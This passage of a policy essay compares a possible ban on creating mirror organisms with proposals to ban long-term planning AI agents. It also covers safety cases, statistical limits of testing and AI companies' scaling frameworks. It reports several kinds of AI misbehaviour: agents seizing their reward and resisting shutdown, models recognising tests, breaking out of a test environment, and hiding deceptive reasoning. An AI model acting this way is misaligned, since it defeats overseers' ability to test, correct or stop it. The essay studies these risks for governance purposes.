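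Zhu thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science, and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature when that research could have medical benefits. If he is right about the science, a ban on creating the organism itself would hold back almost no research for now. His objection is stronger against restrictions on mirror ribosomes and other precursors, which are much closer to being made and have uses of their own.

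A poll suggests that agreement is weaker than the official statements imply. At an October 2025 workshop in Washington for about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff, only 27% of those polled supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, while 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. However, 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) nevertheless lists as a point of consensus that efforts to create such organisms should not proceed. Some participants may have opposed the experiment without wanting a formal ban on it.

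Gillum and his co-authors, who organised the workshop, propose "evidence gates" for the steps in between. When researchers reached a stated milestone, reviewers would reassess the risks and benefits before anyone went further. The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that such adaptive rules offer little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it may be too late to respond once someone first succeeds.

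Gates could still be useful early on. Reviewers deciding whether to allow a mirror ribosome could learn much from work on ordinary ribosomes and mirror proteins, though they would also have to consider who might copy the result. Reviewers at a gate just before the first organism would need evidence that nobody can safely collect. Regulators could therefore ban the organism and still permit some precursors conditionally.

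### Why agreement was easier than it would be for AI

Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, call mirror life a rare opportunity to prevent a global threat from emerging. No army has a mirror organism to give up, and no company sells one. The scientists who abandoned the goal of creating one lost an exciting project and some grants, but they could keep working on synthetic cells and mirror molecules.

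Frontier AI shares some of these features. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would also come before any company is known to have the capability, and some AI agents may be impossible to test safely. But AI companies already use precursors to self-improvement every day, such as models that write their code. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which should make a ban easier to enforce, though these same companies are automating their research.

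Despite the resemblance, the financial incentives differ. Mirror molecules are useful without mirror life, and chemists can make them without getting much closer to creating it. But AI companies earn their revenue from the same models they use to build the next ones, and supporters of self-improving AI know of no other way to get the rapid scientific progress they expect from it.

Some people who work on AI have still asked for limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. They asked for the means to slow the work, not for a ban. Adamala could also stop her own mirror-cell research, while an AI company can replace an employee who refuses to continue.

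## AI agents that may be impossible to test safely

Nobody can find out how dangerous a mirror bacterium is without making one. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a similar argument about a class of AI systems in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* (2024). They proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

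An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the one it predicts will best serve a given goal over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author and then a researcher at UC Berkeley, explained the proposal in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group.

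### Why such an agent might resist control

The main example is an agent built by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for doing well and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and receives a reward whenever a supervisor approves its work. It can get rewards by running the warehouse well, but if it is capable enough, it could also take over the system that records approvals and give itself the maximum reward indefinitely. The supervisor would then try to shut it down, so the agent would get more reward by preventing that. In short, Cohen argues that very advanced reinforcement learners are good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward means eliminating threats to it.

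The longer version of Cohen's argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out the possibility that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and experimenting with such tampering must have little downside for it. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build them. His case for a ban therefore rests as much on this lack of knowledge as on evidence of danger.

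The argument applies to any AI agent that behaves as if it had a strategy, even if it has no desires. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give the example of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

### The testing dilemma

A regulator could try to test each agent and ban only the dangerous ones. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley institute where Cohen worked, asks how anyone could learn whether an AI would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so. The argument against relying on tests goes like this:

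1. Some agents could escape human control if they had an opportunity, and the tester needs to know whether a particular agent would take it.
2. If the test offers a real opportunity, the agent may actually escape, and people may be unable to regain control.
3. If the test offers a fake opportunity, the result is informative only if the agent cannot tell that it is fake.
4. A sufficiently capable agent can tell.
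5. Developers deploy only agents that pass, so a dangerous agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until it is over.

Safe and dangerous agents would then both pass the contained test. Testing them without containment could tell them apart, but it might cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent.

Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that models under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 left their test environment and entered another company's systems. Models can also recognise some tests. Kovařík and colleagues cite production models that did so by 2025, and the OpenAI models in 2026 were trying to cheat on what they knew was a test. These cases support the argument but do not prove that a capable agent would recognise every test. An agent might not need to recognise tests, however. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be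 Regulated*, points out that it could behave well until a preset date, by which time developers would have deployed it.

How much we can learn from a test depends heavily on what the agent knows. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, deploys it if it never inserts a security flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers don't want.

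If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of its tasks at random, it would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. But if it could always tell tests from real use, it would pass every test and sabotage the company's work afterwards. A clean record would then leave the company's estimate at 50%.

Now suppose a misaligned assistant can never tell testing from real use, so it must choose one rate of sabotage for both. If it gains only from sabotage, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts an average of 10 flaws over the 10,000 uses. A clean record is useful evidence but far from proof of safety, because it lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%.

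Real use might contain a sign that no tester could fake. An agent that expects to see this sign eventually can behave well until it appears, so extra tests will make no difference. If only tests contain obvious signs, an agent may misbehave when it sees none, and a sufficiently realistic test could catch it. Testers therefore need to know which signs the agent can recognise, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

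This changes the break-even model. If tests are completely uninformative, reviewers approve dangerous agents as often as safe ones, so *a* equals 1 − *r*. Review then does better than a ban only when

$$(1-p)B > pH + \frac{c}{1-r}$$

A review based on uninformative tests is never the best choice. With the original figures for everything except *a* and *H*, a ban does better than review once *H* exceeds about 93 units. Below that, review does better than a ban, but allowing every agent does better still, because reviewers reject safe and dangerous agents at the same rate and review adds a cost.

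### Which agents the ban would cover

The ban would apply to a long-term planning agent capable enough to escape control and take over infrastructure. Regulators cannot safely test a finished agent for this level of capability, so they would have to decide before training whether the ban applies. Cohen suggests listing capabilities that would allow an escape, then estimating the resources and training methods that could produce them. Under the rule in the *Science* article, which Osogami quotes, an agent counts as dangerously capable if its developers use "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The word "potentially" means doubtful cases fall under the ban.

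The most obvious resource to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Cohen called it a crude measure. In 2024 he said only that a safe limit might be 10 to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities. This presumption creates duties for the model's provider but does not ban the model.

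Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks they would not pursue radically superhuman projects however good the imitation became. In 2024 he described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid" of human imitation and weak reinforcement learning. He has also designed an agent that would work with a person in a sealed room and receive rewards only for what happened before the door opened. The agent would gain nothing by influencing the outside world, so it would probably not meet the definition of a long-term planner. Cohen admits that this isolation would make the agent inconvenient for some businesses.

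A cautious limit would also stop harmless agents. Cohen would, in effect, accept stopping many of them to avoid approving one dangerous agent, because he doubts that researchers can define precisely which agents are dangerous and thinks regulators cannot wait until they do.

Osogami argues that measuring training compute leaves out much of what makes an agent capable. Agents also use inference compute, the computing they do while working on a task, to search for plans and reason about them. Inference compute is difficult to limit because many copies can work in parallel, reuse one another's results or continue learning. He would instead restrict how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

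Either measure could catch an agent that needed little training compute. But a limit on an agent's actions protects people only if the agent cannot get around it. A limit on training avoids this problem by preventing the agent from being built. That is a strong reason to keep some limit on training, even a crude one, for the agents that worry Cohen most.

### What a safety case would have to show

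Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced planner was safe. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, calls for banning long-term planning agents "until proven safe", which would require developers to know how to build "understandable, transparent, fully controllable" ones. Neither condition specifies how strong the proof must be.

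A safety case is one way to present such a proof. Regulators of Britain's nuclear industry began using them in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI in six steps. Suppose a company wants a planning agent to run its research computers for six months:

1. **Define the system and the decision.** The company describes the agent, its monitoring software, the staff who supervise it and the six-month period.
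2. **Specify unacceptable outcomes.** "The agent causes a catastrophe" is too vague to check, so the company might specify that the agent must never copy itself to an outside server.
3. **Justify assumptions about the setting.** For example, the company must show that outsiders cannot steal the model and that staff will follow the access rules.
4. **Divide the system into parts.** One part might be a single copy of the agent together with the program that monitors it.
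5. **Assess each part separately.** The company estimates how likely one copy is to get past its monitor and reach an unacceptable outcome.
6. **Assess the parts together.** Several copies might achieve together what none could do alone, or an agent and its monitor might cooperate.

The company must then argue that the total probability of catastrophe over the six months is below a limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example, with lower limits for worse outcomes, and describe four kinds of argument a company could use.

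| Argument | What the company must show | Difficulty with a capable planner |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent could not cause the harm even without restrictions | The ban covers agents that probably could |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the agent from causing the harm | Testers must anticipate its best strategy for evading them |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could cause the harm but will not | It may be behaving well only because it recognises a test |
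| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the agent safe | Someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and found no well-established methods for supporting the other three arguments. Inability is therefore the best-developed argument, but it is also the hardest to make for the agents Cohen wants to ban.

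Some safety engineers think AI researchers have borrowed the form of a safety case without enough of its substance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases often treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems just before deployment. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". By this standard, the company should explain why its training method produces a controllable agent and how it dealt with hazards during development. Such evidence would help with the testing dilemma because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves during a test, but providing it requires knowledge that Cohen says nobody has.

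Even a sound safety case may leave considerable doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined seven components from a case about cyberattacks. Reviewers would need 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the combined conclusion. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 99.93% confidence in each component if a full case had 70 of them. Supporting a claim with several independent arguments could make this easier, but Barrett and colleagues left open whether anyone could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic harms.

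### Three million clean trials

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

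A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the agent probably fails less than once in 333 trials. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the same rule to the laboratory infection records.

To show that an agent fails no more than once in a million trials, testers need three million trials without a failure. If each trial took a day, 1,000 copies working in parallel would need more than eight years to finish. Even then, an agent that failed once in a million uses would have about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses.

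The conditions must also stay the same. If the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old trials tested a different system from the one it wants to use. A self-improving agent would change repeatedly by design, so testers might never finish with one version before the next replaced it.

Published test results rarely fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which AI developers had reported zero or almost zero failures or successes. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and a thousand such attempts may reveal very little about another task. An Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times. Neither OpenAI's count of attempts nor Anthropic's count of tasks can serve as *n* in the formula.

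Better statistics can solve part of the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides a way to keep testing until the estimated chance of a previously unseen failure is low enough. The method stays valid even though the tester uses the results to decide when to stop, a practice that can invalidate simpler calculations. But its basic form assumes that inputs are independent and come from the same distribution. It therefore gives no guarantee about an agent that can recognise tests and behaves differently once testing ends, whether that agent has passed a thousand tests or three million.

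Kaur shows that for any fixed testing budget, some harms are too rare for a clean test record to be useful evidence of safety. He argues that in those cases researchers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require another kind of evidence.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A safety case can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby raised this doubt about Fouchier's calculation, citing *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). The paper uses particle colliders as its example. Some people had feared that high-energy collisions might destroy the Earth, and physicists had calculated that they would not. *Probing the Improbable* points out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound.

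Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The total risk is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is 1 chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The total is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

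This is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No argument is reliable enough to establish such a number as the total risk.

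The same calculation applies to an AI agent. Suppose its safety case puts the chance of escape at 1 in 1 million, reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The total risk is then about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the stated figure. Another three million trials without an escape could reduce that risk by less than 2% unless they also made reviewers more confident in the argument.

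If an estimate of one in a million is mistaken, the true risk could be lower by at most one in a million, but it could be higher by far more. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because every argument might be wrong. Ord and his colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

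Independent arguments for the safety of a strategic agent are hard to find. A company might combine the agent's test results with the agent's explanations of its own behaviour. But if the agent has recognised the test and adopted one strategy for passing it, both kinds of evidence reflect that strategy. Kaur uses a theorem from information theory to show that more evidence of this kind cannot overcome this shared dependence. The company needs evidence the agent's strategy cannot influence.

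### Weaker models and gradual scaling

Researchers could start with agents too weak to escape. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests tracking whether methods for reducing deception and other unwanted behaviour keep working as models grow. If they do, controlling stronger models may be relatively easy. If they don't, developers have a reason to stop before building one that could escape.

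*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) replies more directly to Cohen. It divides the risk into a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and measures 13 aspects of these. The results suggest that researchers can predict loss of control before it happens. Such predictions are useful for deciding which models need more scrutiny. But researchers have no case of irreversible loss of control to check the predictions against, and an agent that is good at evading monitoring could distort the measurements.

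Cohen thinks results from weaker models could be badly misleading. He says hundreds of papers might show over several years that a technique works on the most advanced agents of the time, yet be irrelevant to the first agent that recognises its tests. That is too sweeping, since a weak agent's attempt to deceive its testers is a useful warning. Its good behaviour is much less reassuring, because the agent may lack the ability that would make a stronger one dangerous. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s were better substitutes because researchers could expect them to stay weak.

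Staged scaling would let developers increase an agent's abilities a little at a time. AI companies already retest models after set increases in computing power, and a regulator could require a new safety case each time. Osogami proposes much smaller steps. In the simplest version of his rule, the agent may take *T* actions before a person intervenes if every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions has a very low risk.

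This limits what an agent can do if reviewers make an early mistake, and helps developers keep real use close to the conditions they have tested. But the chance of a mistake grows with each stage. Raising an agent's limit from 1,000 actions to about a million takes ten stages if the limit doubles each time. If reviewers have a 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent at each stage, the chance that they do so at least once is nearly 10%. An agent could also behave well at every stage until it had enough freedom to escape. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that abilities might jump suddenly, and that people cannot learn by trial and error if the first serious error is irreversible.

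### Mathematical proof and inspection

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. An agent cannot undermine such a proof by behaving well only during tests. Kovařík and colleagues suggest using formal verification to restrict the actions an agent can take. For example, engineers might prove that a program never sends the agent's messages outside without a valid approval code.

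It is harder to prove that the agent won't persuade an employee to provide the code. To verify that people will keep control, someone must first express "control" as a mathematical statement that covers every important way of losing it. Better automated proof tools can help prove the statement, but they cannot ensure that it is complete. The proof also assumes that the hardware and software match their mathematical description. Formal verification therefore looks more useful for securing parts of an agent's surroundings than for proving the whole arrangement safe.

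Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works by examining its internal computations. If they could reliably detect an agent's plan to escape this way, they would not need to give it a real opportunity to do so, which could resolve the dilemma. However, Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that the relevant safety arguments would probably require fundamental research advances. Kovařík and colleagues warned in 2025 that strategic agents might make interpretability tests less informative too.

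Training can make deception harder to detect. Kovařík and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning and eventually learned to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour. That experiment concerned the model's written reasoning, and its internal computations may be harder to disguise. Still, although finding a plan to escape would justify refusing approval, finding none would justify granting it only if researchers knew that their methods rarely missed such plans.

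Developers may also be able to get many of the benefits without building long-term planners. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without pursuing goals in the world. If it could produce most of the discoveries people want from advanced agents, Cohen's ban would hold back science much less. Companies that want AI to run projects for months without supervision would still have to give up the agents best suited to the job.

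## AI company frameworks: continuing only if safeguards are shown

The companies that build AI agents have mostly decided for themselves what they must show before building a stronger one. Anthropic published the first framework for this, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks are the main working example of conditional permission in AI. Each company writes its own standard, runs the tests and grants itself approval, whereas under NIH's 1976 rules other people checked the containment level a researcher proposed.

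### How a framework works

Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels of US laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). The versions in force until early 2026 linked capability thresholds to required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making or using biological weapons. Staff tested new models for this ability. If a model was clearly below the threshold, Anthropic could release it under its ordinary protections, called ASL-2. Otherwise, it needed ASL-3 protections, which included filters to block dangerous answers and better security against theft.

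If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could temporarily weaken the model or postpone its release. The original policy went further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Companies proceed by default when a model tests below a threshold. If the test underestimates the model, nobody asks for the safeguards, which is also what happens when a funder fails to refer a dangerous virus project under P3CO.

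### Automated AI research in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, which is the capability behind the successor experiment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two alternative tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, since doubling the work does not necessarily double the progress.

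OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) distinguishes AI that accelerates research from AI that automates it.

| Company | Threshold | What the company must do | Does it cover training and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace its whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Publish a risk report, with an outside review, and carry out listed security and monitoring projects | Reports cover internal use; Anthropic promises to delay training only in certain competitive situations |
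| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Meet a security standard | Security applies to internal models |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes, both |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI | Strengthen security and review a safety case | Covers release and large-scale internal use, but contains no firm promise to stop training |

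The differences matter because self-improvement would happen inside the company, perhaps months before any customer saw the result. A rule that applied only at release would not cover the experiment. Of these frameworks, only OpenAI's requires the company to stop developing a model when it reaches the threshold, and by then the model can already do the research.

Anthropic's reports cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But if Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The public could therefore learn of the experiment after it has begun.

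### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and chose, on its own, to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race Anthropic had hoped to avoid began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024) estimated that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei hoped that the 2023 policy would instead put pressure on competitors to make similar commitments, and eventually lead to binding rules.

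The early revisions were modest. In October 2024 Anthropic made the policy more flexible but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also admitted some lapses, listed on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

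In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that standard. The change may have been reasonable, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but a standard does not constrain a company much if the company can amend it just before having to meet it.

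In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither outsiders, nor their own staff, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

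Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. In the break-even model, this amounts to claiming that the evasion rate *e* is close to 1 when only one company holds back. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

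Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy makes no such commitment for a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

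*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, had argued that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did, because at least one rival never would. That objection applies to the second of these promises but not to the first, which Anthropic could have to keep on its own. A better criticism is that the revision weakens the policy's original purpose. If a company pauses regardless of what its rivals do, they have an example to match, but if it waits for them, they have a reason to wait too.

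The other companies qualify their commitments in similar ways. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that whether it adopted its protocols would depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones.

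### What happened near the thresholds

In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to launch, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and rivals were preparing their own releases. After nearly a week, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

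Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the biological weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Doubt led to more protection, which is how the burden of proof is meant to work. The decision was easier because the filters and security measures were nearly ready, so Anthropic did not have to choose between delaying a valuable model and releasing it without them.

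The same approach worked less well for AI research. The 2025 policy had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do whether or not a model crossed the threshold.

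Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold. A separate threshold for sabotage covers some of the same danger and can apply to much weaker systems, but the remaining threshold for automated research is replacing the whole research staff or doubling progress. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

Companies have also held back powerful models for longer periods. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from release for four months in 2026. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra later recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading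 it. It also reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

If that account is right, OpenAI went ahead with the release despite its testers' doubt. A rule that required proof of safety would have stopped it. The pause was expensive and gave OpenAI time to improve its security and run more tests, but it did not resolve whether the tests could be trusted.

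### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

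Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He called the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected it to delay the arrival of dangerous AI by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, but notes that its model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Anthropic continues smaller experiments during the delay, so it keeps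 finding better methods to use when the large run starts.

The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model while AI was automating research. The same forecasters estimate that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

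These estimates count only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive. If the security work prevents a rival or a government from stealing the next model, the six weeks could be worth far more than two or three days. Still, the estimates suggest the delay gives alignment researchers very little extra time. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used the analogy of driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and wrote that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he needed to stop the car.

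The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. It accepts that the date moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

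Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he adds. Under this approach, Anthropic would continue unless there was evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requires a developer to show that its work is safe. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

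### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had conceded a related problem in September. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

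Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

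Zvi thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a report on how a company secures its models could help someone steal them. But the company also has commercial reasons to call information confidential. A delay of a few weeks can also make a warning useless if the model is already in use.

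Even so, the access has produced evidence that outsiders could not have collected. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

METR's measurement is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold, because METR measured well-specified tasks and the threshold concerns overall capabilities. The baselines also differ. In April, Anthropic's policy compared the speed of progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without such help. This added requirement makes a false alarm less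 likely, but a real alarm would come later.

Anthropic likened METR staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to a regulator that can restrict what the bank does. METR can tell the public what it finds, while Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, if their argument for proceeding relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose.

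### The European code of practice

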